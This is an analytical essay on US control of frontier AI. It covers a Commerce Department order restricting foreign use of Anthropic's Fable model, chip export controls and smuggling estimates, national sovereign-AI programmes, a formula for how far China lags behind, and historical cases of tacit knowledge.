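US law requires a licence to export certain goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending an "is informed" letter. It had previously used such letters to block sales of AI chips to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, which is why the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

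Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever supported a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person. The second also seems a poor fit, since most of the people affected had no connection with those countries.

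Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are the easiest to treat as technology, and a short-lived rule of 2025 did control them. But foreign customers never receive a closed model's weights, so this would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.
- **Dangerous answers.** Working attack code could arguably count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need the further claim that Anthropic's filters can't reliably block them.
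- **Any use of the running model.** Anthropic's description of the order suggests that it covered this. A French company that asked Fable to correct a letter would then be receiving an export.

The third is the new one. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been needed if the department already had that power. If the department does have it, it could also restrict foreign use of many other American cloud services.

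One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Now that the government has lifted the controls, a court may never rule on the order.

### What has applied since July

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on the review of new models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It asks officials to design a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based partly on secret tests of cyber ability. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

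Officials completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A developer can decline a review, but it has known since June that the Commerce Department can stop its sales within hours.

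It is less clear how far officials choose individual customers. In July 2026, CNBC cited two people who said that the Trump administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, republished by ChinaTechNews). A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases. In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) calls the result a licensing regime whose rules officials seem to invent as they go.

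American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the review (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This exemption is odd if the review is meant to prevent misuse, since a check before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterwards.

Allies have no published guarantee of access. Macron raised the matter with other G7 leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at Evian on 17 June. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks about supplying the most advanced models through trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework lets developers share models with foreign governments.

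Britain's experience suggests that the terms of access have become stricter. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June release. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that by September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them. Ordinary foreign customers have fared better, since Anthropic has put two more versions of Fable on general sale.

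### Who gains from the power to cut access

The argument for this power starts with the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers can use closed models through ordinary accounts, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did with Claude in 2025. Closed models are also the only kind that a government can withdraw after release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of this. Days before the letter, he argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, provided there is protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

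The dispute is mostly about what evidence should be enough to justify an order and whom the order should affect. The June letter gave no details of the danger and treated a Canadian hospital the same as a Russian intelligence service. A narrower order could have exempted allied governments and infrastructure operators, but Anthropic would have needed a way to identify them.

CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, argues that the shutdown order hurt the people who defend computer systems, although its purpose was to stop attackers. Defenders generally obey such an order, but attackers can get around it by using stolen accounts, other companies' models or downloaded weights.

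Critics also expect customers to look elsewhere. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, points out that the same administration wants other countries to buy American AI. In July, War on the Rocks, a national security publication, warned that each unpredictable interruption pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. These are early predictions. Kahn reports that customers in Europe, and some in the United States, were talking about fallbacks and open models, but these discussions don't show that sales fell.

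How much a cut-off hurts a customer depends on the best model the customer can still use. Losing one American model does almost no harm if another American company sells an equally good one. A customer cut off from all American models has to use the best open-weight model, which keeps it a few months behind for as long as the ban lasts and open models keep pace.

This makes cutting off access more effective against dependent states than against China, which has its own frontier developers. A ban would mainly stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, if they could not get around it. The United States therefore gains bargaining power over its allies, at least until they find another supplier, but little advantage over its main rival.

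### Encryption and GPS

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Encryption spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had lifted most of the controls by 2000. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

Encryption is a poor comparison for a closed model. Anyone with a description of an encryption method could write the program and run it on an ordinary computer, but someone who uses Fable every day has no copy of it and learns little about how to build one. The comparison works much better for published weights, which people can copy as freely as encryption software. It also works for methods that researchers publish or take with them to a new job, although using these methods to train a model requires a great deal of compute.

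GPS, the US satellite navigation system, resembles a closed model more closely, as a service that one state can switch off. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friendly states duplicate a vital service they might lose, because they can't fully trust a promise to keep it running.

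GPS supports that conclusion about motive, but it is much weaker evidence that duplicates of frontier AI would succeed. A navigation system has a fairly fixed job. Once Galileo could locate a ship or a phone accurately enough, Europe had what it needed, even if GPS later improved. A state that spends ten years matching today's best language model will have a model that is ten years out of date. States cut off from a closed model can also download a slightly older one for free, which a state cut off from GPS in 1999 could not do. Most states threatened with a cut-off will therefore probably run someone else's open-weight model, and far fewer will try to build a rival to Claude.

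### What national programmes have bought

Many governments are nevertheless spending heavily on what they call sovereign AI. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the compute used to develop and run frontier models and account for all 50 top-ranked models. Among programmes elsewhere, the United Arab Emirates and Japan make up more than two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed.

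| State | What it is building or funding | What it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models; a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus; about $148 billion deployed at home and abroad since early 2024 | US chips, on terms that limit cooperation with China |
| European Union | A €200 billion investment target; four or five centres with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips; affordable electricity, which costs industry about twice the US price |
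| India | Sarvam's models for Indian languages; a supercomputer paid for by the UAE | Foreign chips and capital |
| Japan | Domestic models and compute for selected uses | Global supply chains |

About 70 percent of the efforts at independence that CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, and in four-fifths of those cases the partner is American, which is about 56 percent of the total. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly ends up depending on a different part of the American industry.

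Even if Europe completes all five of its centres, they will have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already at Colossus 2, a single American site belonging to SpaceXAI.

India's programme uses its models in health and education, and they serve languages that American companies have less reason to support, so the programme should probably not count as a failed attempt to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language or specialised field costs under $10 million.

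### Running models at home or training them there

A state that wants protection from a cut-off needs to be able to run a model itself, which is much easier than training one. About sixteen AI chips would be enough to run a minimal copy of Kimi K3. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64, but even 64 would cost only about $2 to $3 million.

Training at the frontier also gets more expensive each year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Suppose a state paid $300 million for such a run in 2026. To stay at the frontier in 2029 it would need:

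$300 million × 2.4³ ≈ $4.1 billion

If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, rebuilding the 2026 model in 2029 would cost only:

$300 million ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ $13 million

Both figures leave out researchers' pay and failed experiments, and the growth rates may change. But the two figures differ about 300-fold, which explains why a state might sensibly buy the ability to run models without trying to train frontier models itself.

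Britain has more or less made this choice. It is spending £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is training a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what a frontier training cluster needs. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain's remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic, because it can't buy assured access to American frontier models.

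One proposal is for dependent states to use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Each state would store the weights itself and regularly practise switching over, because a foreign host could withdraw an open model as easily as a closed one. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

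Using both American and Chinese suppliers may be hard in practice. The UAE accepted limits on cooperation with China to get American chips, and China could restrict its companies' models too. States with something to trade could instead ask for advance notice of restrictions, published criteria and exemptions for allies. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Customers abroad also provide a growing share of American developers' revenue, which gives the companies a reason to lobby for the same terms.

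## Computing power and chip export controls

Almost any government can buy the few servers it takes to run a downloaded model, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips working together. The United States has most of the world's supply of these chips and uses export controls to limit how many reach China.

### Who has the chips

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it (GZERO Media, *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, 2026). The United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 10 percent, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined.

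China's share of chips by number is 18 percent, but its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes this difference to export controls and to China's reliance on weaker types of chips.

The estimates are based on customs records, which are unusually informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The records are unreliable for chips that smugglers mislabel or that Chinese factories package themselves, so if the figure for China is wrong, it is more likely too low than too high.

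Epoch AI's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) estimates that more than 60 very large AI data centres, built or under construction by July 2026, have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit. That is roughly 27 percent of the world's AI compute, so the total would be about 44 million H100s, with 32 million in the United States and 4.4 million in China. Only three of the 60 largest sites are in China.

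So compute is widely available only in small amounts. Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, is only the entry level, and the leading developers spend far more. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the £2 billion that Britain is spending on public compute up to 2030 would cover less than a month of Anthropic's costs.

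### Why training needs so many more chips

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the finished model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. Training a useful model takes trillions of tokens. The chips must also combine their adjustments after every batch, so they need very fast links to each other. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to be linked, so they can run in different cities.

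An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that during training. At that rate a cluster of 100,000 does 4 × 10^19 operations a second, and a training run of 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Sixteen such chips, about the number needed to run a copy of Kimi K3, would take 500 years. Serving millions of users takes many more chips and accounts for much of Anthropic's spending. But no export control could plausibly stop a state from getting enough chips to run a few hundred copies for its ministries.

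### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. The exporter first works out whether a chip is powerful enough to count, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in 2022.

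If a chip is over the threshold, the exporter then checks the destination and the end user. China is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and shipments to a company headquartered there may need a licence even if they go to its offices elsewhere. Certain uses, such as in some supercomputers, can also require a licence. Officials may review applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means they normally refuse.

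The controls apply well outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, but because they use American technology, the chips are subject to US rules. A destination's status can also change quickly. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of two restricted country groups and into a favoured one, which made more exceptions to the licence requirement available.

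The table compares four chips with the limits that have applied to sales to customers in China since January 2026. Those limits require a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored numbers, often determines how fast a model can generate text.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence policy for China |
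| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, as described in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, the whole series of controls is meant to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips.

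The 2022 threshold restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but almost as much processing power as the restricted versions. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model R1 is built on.

In October 2023, BIS dropped its test of link speed and added one for performance relative to a chip's area, according to the National Law Review. It also closed a second gap by requiring exporters, from 17 November 2023, to have a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need.

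The Biden administration's last step, the "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, was much broader. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for about 18 close allies and limits for most other countries. The basic limit was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, though approved companies could build more. One type of approval let a company headquartered in an allied country ship chips to data centres almost anywhere except embargoed states such as China, according to JD Supra, a legal commentary site.

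The rule also controlled, for the first time, the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Restricting chips alone would achieve little if a rival could obtain a trained model's weights instead of training its own. BIS did not control open weights, since anyone could already download them.

The US never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. In the same announcement, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US law, according to the firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

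### Loosening and tightening in 2026

In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of that product's shipments to US customers.

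That last condition is less strict than it sounds, because it would allow the two countries' stocks of H200s to approach a ratio of two to one, while the ratio for all AI compute is about seven to one. The effect on the overall gap depends on how many H200s Americans buy and how many licences BIS grants. Newer and much better chips remain off limits.

Meanwhile, a drafting accident had reopened the gap that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed in 2023. The diffusion rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad into a new section of the regulations, which BIS then said it would not enforce. Some exporters wondered whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* stated that the requirement had applied all along, but let data centres keep using the chips they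 already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments* says the administration left the gap open for a year, and reports that nobody knows how many chips were exported through it.

Even if fully enforced, the export controls would have let Chinese companies rent computing power. A Malaysian company could buy the chips, put them in a data centre in Malaysia and sell computing time to a customer in Beijing, without any chips being sold to a Chinese company.

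The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, targets remote use of advanced chips. It requires a licence to ship them to a data centre, "wherever located", if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The bureau reviews these applications case by case. A centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and one that already had them must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

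This part of the rule applies wherever the data centre is located. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries, but a rule limited to those countries would not reach the Chinese companies, which were renting elsewhere. News reports also date the rule differently because BIS announced it on 15 November and published it four days later.

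"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, counted across linked data centres, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Each H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Training a model on that many chips would take about a year for 10^25 operations and ten years for 10^26. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power to run models or do small experiments, but not enough in one place to train frontier models.

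The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt there if the exporter files reports. The rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on the doubtful legal theory that remote use of a model is an export. This rule avoids that problem by controlling chip shipments.

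### Smuggling

Chips also reach China in violation of the rules. SemiAnalysis, a company that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to 0.8 to 1.2 million chips, or roughly eight to twelve clusters of 100,000.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis tracks AI chip shipments across the industry and finds far fewer chips in data centres outside China than were shipped. Trade statistics also suggest that servers reach China indirectly. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it sent them. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia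 therefore appears only in the Chinese figure.

A mismatch like this doesn't show what was shipped. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, and any H200s that American exporters sold to China with a licence would also count as Taiwanese goods. Prices are better evidence, because the Malaysian and Indonesian trade records imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, about the price of a server with eight top Nvidia chips and far more than that of an ordinary server. The average rose steeply in 2026.

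SemiAnalysis estimates from these public statistics that the trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which need 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. Public data from 2026 supports about a quarter of the headline estimate. The rest must come from earlier years, from routes that the statistics miss, or from SemiAnalysis's private sources, which outsiders can't check. Nanos and colleagues think re-exports from the United States are the largest route.

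Juniewicz's narrower estimate for earlier years is much lower. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia that China recorded in 2024 and 2025 with the $0.6 billion in exports that Malaysia recorded. Smuggling may have grown since then, but the two estimates also cover different routes. Johnson mentions a single case that would exceed either year's total, the reported $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China.

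Suppliers seem to be taking the November rule seriously. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. However, Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because chips that stay in the country do not count as exports.

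### Chips made in China

China can also make its own chips. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them, but two production steps are hard to do without foreign equipment.

The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell them to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the finest layers several times, which works but is slower and ruins more chips.

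AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate production, and the United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. A Chinese factory that can make enough processors may still lack the memory to finish them.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some industry analysts thought the number was several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained a stockpile of processors made in Taiwan. Huawei's best chip at the time did about 80 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the compute that China had by mid-2026. Huawei's output has very likely grown since. But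 if Kessler's figure is right, Huawei made fewer chips in 2025 than the roughly 220,000 that SemiAnalysis can trace through public records in 2026, and each of those is more powerful than Huawei's.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system. That takes more electricity for the same work, but China has plenty.

### The lag that the chip gap predicts

The formula for a follower's lag, ln k / ln g, can now be tried on real numbers. With 72 percent of the world's compute on one side and 10 percent on the other, k is 7.2. The growth rate g is the product of better methods and more chips. If methods improve 2.83-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for 2012 to 2023, and compute grows 2.5-fold:

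ln 7.2 ÷ ln (2.83 × 2.5) = 1.0 year

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind the best public American models.

The choice of growth rate for compute makes little difference. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the growth of total capacity since 2022 at 3.3-fold. The higher rate shortens the predicted lag by only about six weeks. Other changes matter more:

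| Assumption | k | g | Predicted lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting estimate | 7.2 | 7.1 | 12 months |
| Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | 7.2 | 9.3 | 11 months |
| China's share omits all the smuggled chips | 5 | 7.1 | 10 months |
| Methods improve tenfold a year | 7.2 | 25 | 7 months |
| Distillation saves Chinese developers two-thirds of the compute | 2.4 | 7.1 | 5 months |
| Tenfold methods and distillation together | 2.4 | 25 | 3 months |

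Smuggling on the scale SemiAnalysis estimates would add perhaps the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s to China's 4.4 million, if the chips are of the B200 class, but it would shorten the predicted lag by only two months. To cut the lag to seven months through extra chips alone, Chinese developers would need about 23 percent of the world's compute instead of 10. Rented capacity could supply some of that, but all countries other than the United States and China have only 18 percent between them, and Chinese companies can't be renting most of it.

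Faster progress in methods is a more plausible explanation for the seven-month lag. Methods would have to improve about twelvefold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's rough guess of tenfold. Distillation could have the same effect by letting Chinese developers get more from each chip.

Comparing national totals may also be misleading. American compute is divided among several competing developers, who use much of it to serve customers. A Chinese company with fewer customers could use a larger share of its chips for training, so the ratio between the two countries' best-equipped training teams could be well below 7.2. It could also be higher, since China's compute is divided among many companies too, and nobody outside the American and Chinese companies has the figures needed to calculate it.

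Some of the mismatch may arise because the observed lag understates the true one. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions, and no outside test includes models that American developers have not released. If the true lag is closer to 10 months, little of the mismatch remains.

The lag can be explained without all of these factors. Distillation and a tenfold improvement in methods would together predict a lag of three months, well below the seven-month average, so either their effects are smaller than assumed or something else is holding Chinese developers back. They may lack some of the leaders' methods, although the formula assumes they have them all.

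### Whether the controls work

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, and the researcher Lennart Heim argue that compute is the durable American advantage. The physical facts support this. Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file of weights, only a few companies make the necessary machines and memory, and a new factory takes years to build. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) also expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power, but they make the weaker claim that democracies have only a "narrow window" to pull ahead.

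The essay *The LLM Mirage*, by contrast, treats compute as something that determined rivals can get. That is right for running models but not for training at the frontier. Four years of export controls have left China with a tenth of the world's compute, and the American share is still rising. Smuggling doesn't show that the controls have failed either, because buyers who pay a premium for smuggled chips and risk losing their supply presumably do so because Chinese chips are not good enough or too scarce.

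How much of the gap the controls caused is harder to estimate. American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls, because they have more money and more paying customers. In the formula, each doubling of k lengthens the lag by ln 2 ÷ ln g, which is about four months at the slower rate of improvement in methods and two and a half at the faster one. If China would have twice as much compute without the controls, they have lengthened the lag by two and a half to four months. Even at the slower rate, they would have to cut China's compute to an eighth of what it would otherwise be to add a year.

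Critics object that the controls also speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Huawei's main obstacle used to be that customers preferred Nvidia, and the controls removed that competition. These critics argue that selling China H200s keeps its developers dependent on American technology and deprives Huawei of the revenue it needs to improve. Abiri makes a related point about software, that Chinese developers learned to do more with fewer chips because chips were scarce.

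That argument depends on what limits Chinese production. Cutting off Nvidia helps Huawei grow if Huawei is short of customers. But if it is short of lithography machines and memory, extra customers mostly mean longer queues, and H200 sales add to China's total supply of chips. The evidence from 2025 favours the second account, since Chinese companies were smuggling chips while Huawei could presumably have sold all it made. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022. But protected demand may matter more over ten years than over two, because it pays for research into the missing machines. If that research succeeds, the United States will have lost the Chinese market and its ability to limit China's chip supply.

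Measuring the gap between two countries' models in months also leaves out how many copies each country can run. With equally good models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. The ratio is probably higher, because China can't legally buy the newest chips, which run models better than their raw computing power suggests. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Halving a rival's supply of chips may set its best models back by only a few months, but it also halves the number of agents the rival can run until it gets more chips.

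## Tacit know-how in training models

On some assumptions, Chinese models lag further behind than the chip gap and distillation would predict, so a lack of skill may explain part of the difference. The argument that skill can preserve a lead long predates language models and comes from cases in which a follower had the plans, and often the money and equipment, but still struggled to make the technology work.

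### Lasers and sapphire

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and summed it up in the remark that we can know more than we can tell. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a later definition of it as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone don't transfer it. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would teach someone else to ride.

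The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics by interviewing scientists at laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure (*The TEA Set*, 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had run one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was small, the equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet no laboratory succeeded from written instructions alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had first been in contact with people who had a working laser.

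A later case shows that such contact can pass on know-how. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported quality factors of up to 4 × 10^8 in sapphire crystals (a higher number means that vibrations die away more slowly). No Western laboratory could get above about 5 × 10^7. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted one of the Russians for a week, without success. In June 1999, after the same Russian had returned for another week, the group measured more than 10^8.

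The Russian scientist hung the crystal from a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group did, and spent half as long pumping air out before each run, so he could do more runs. He would also make tiny adjustments for days before accepting a low reading. A paper could have explained these details in a paragraph, but nobody in Moscow had realised that the Glasgow group needed them.

Collins lists five reasons why knowledge may pass only through personal contact. People hide their tricks, they don't know what others need to hear, some things have to be shown, people don't notice that some of what they do matters, and nobody can yet explain some abilities. Collins found no sign of the fifth reason in the sapphire case. So most of what people call tacit knowledge can eventually be written down or built into equipment, and the question for a state is how long that takes.

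Personal contact also built trust that a result was real. The Glasgow group believed the Russian result after a few days in Moscow, and that belief kept them going through months of failure. A physicist made a similar point to Collins about helium-neon lasers, saying, "Once you know it will go you can do it." In AI, followers get this confidence without personal contact whenever a leader releases a model.

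### Nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapons design stopped for long enough, states would partly have to reinvent the bomb. Their best-known evidence is the Soviet programme. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it but needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their research.

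A lack of know-how explains only part of the four years, since the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium as well, in a country devastated by the war. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This suggests a few experienced people aren't enough if they know only parts of the job. But MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to matter more for matching the best weapons than for building a basic one.

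Know-how can also disappear. The United States had trouble refurbishing some of its warheads because it could no longer make a material codenamed Fogbank. It had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

### Why stolen plans did not produce an F-22

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) builds a general theory from cases like these, including Fogbank. It argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves a rising power much time or money. To use foreign designs, a copier needs laboratories, factories and trained workers, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. The copier also needs the designers' tacit knowledge, which is now spread across thousands of people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so one defector could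 explain only a fraction of it.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two attempts to match a rival's weapon. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had little experience of building warships and made poor use of intelligence about the British design. China had far more help in copying the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117, another American stealth aircraft, which crashed in Serbia in 1999.

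China commissioned a stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior in several ways. Small wings near the nose make it easier for radar to detect, and its engines can't sustain supersonic flight efficiently as the F-22's can, even though China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. They also cite estimates that a J-20 costs $100 to $120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, but their figures give 16 to 30 percent.

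Software was among the hardest parts of the F-22, which has 1.7 million lines of code. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) give 5.9 defects per thousand lines as a fairly low error rate, which would still leave about 10,000 defects in the F-22. On tacit knowledge, they quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

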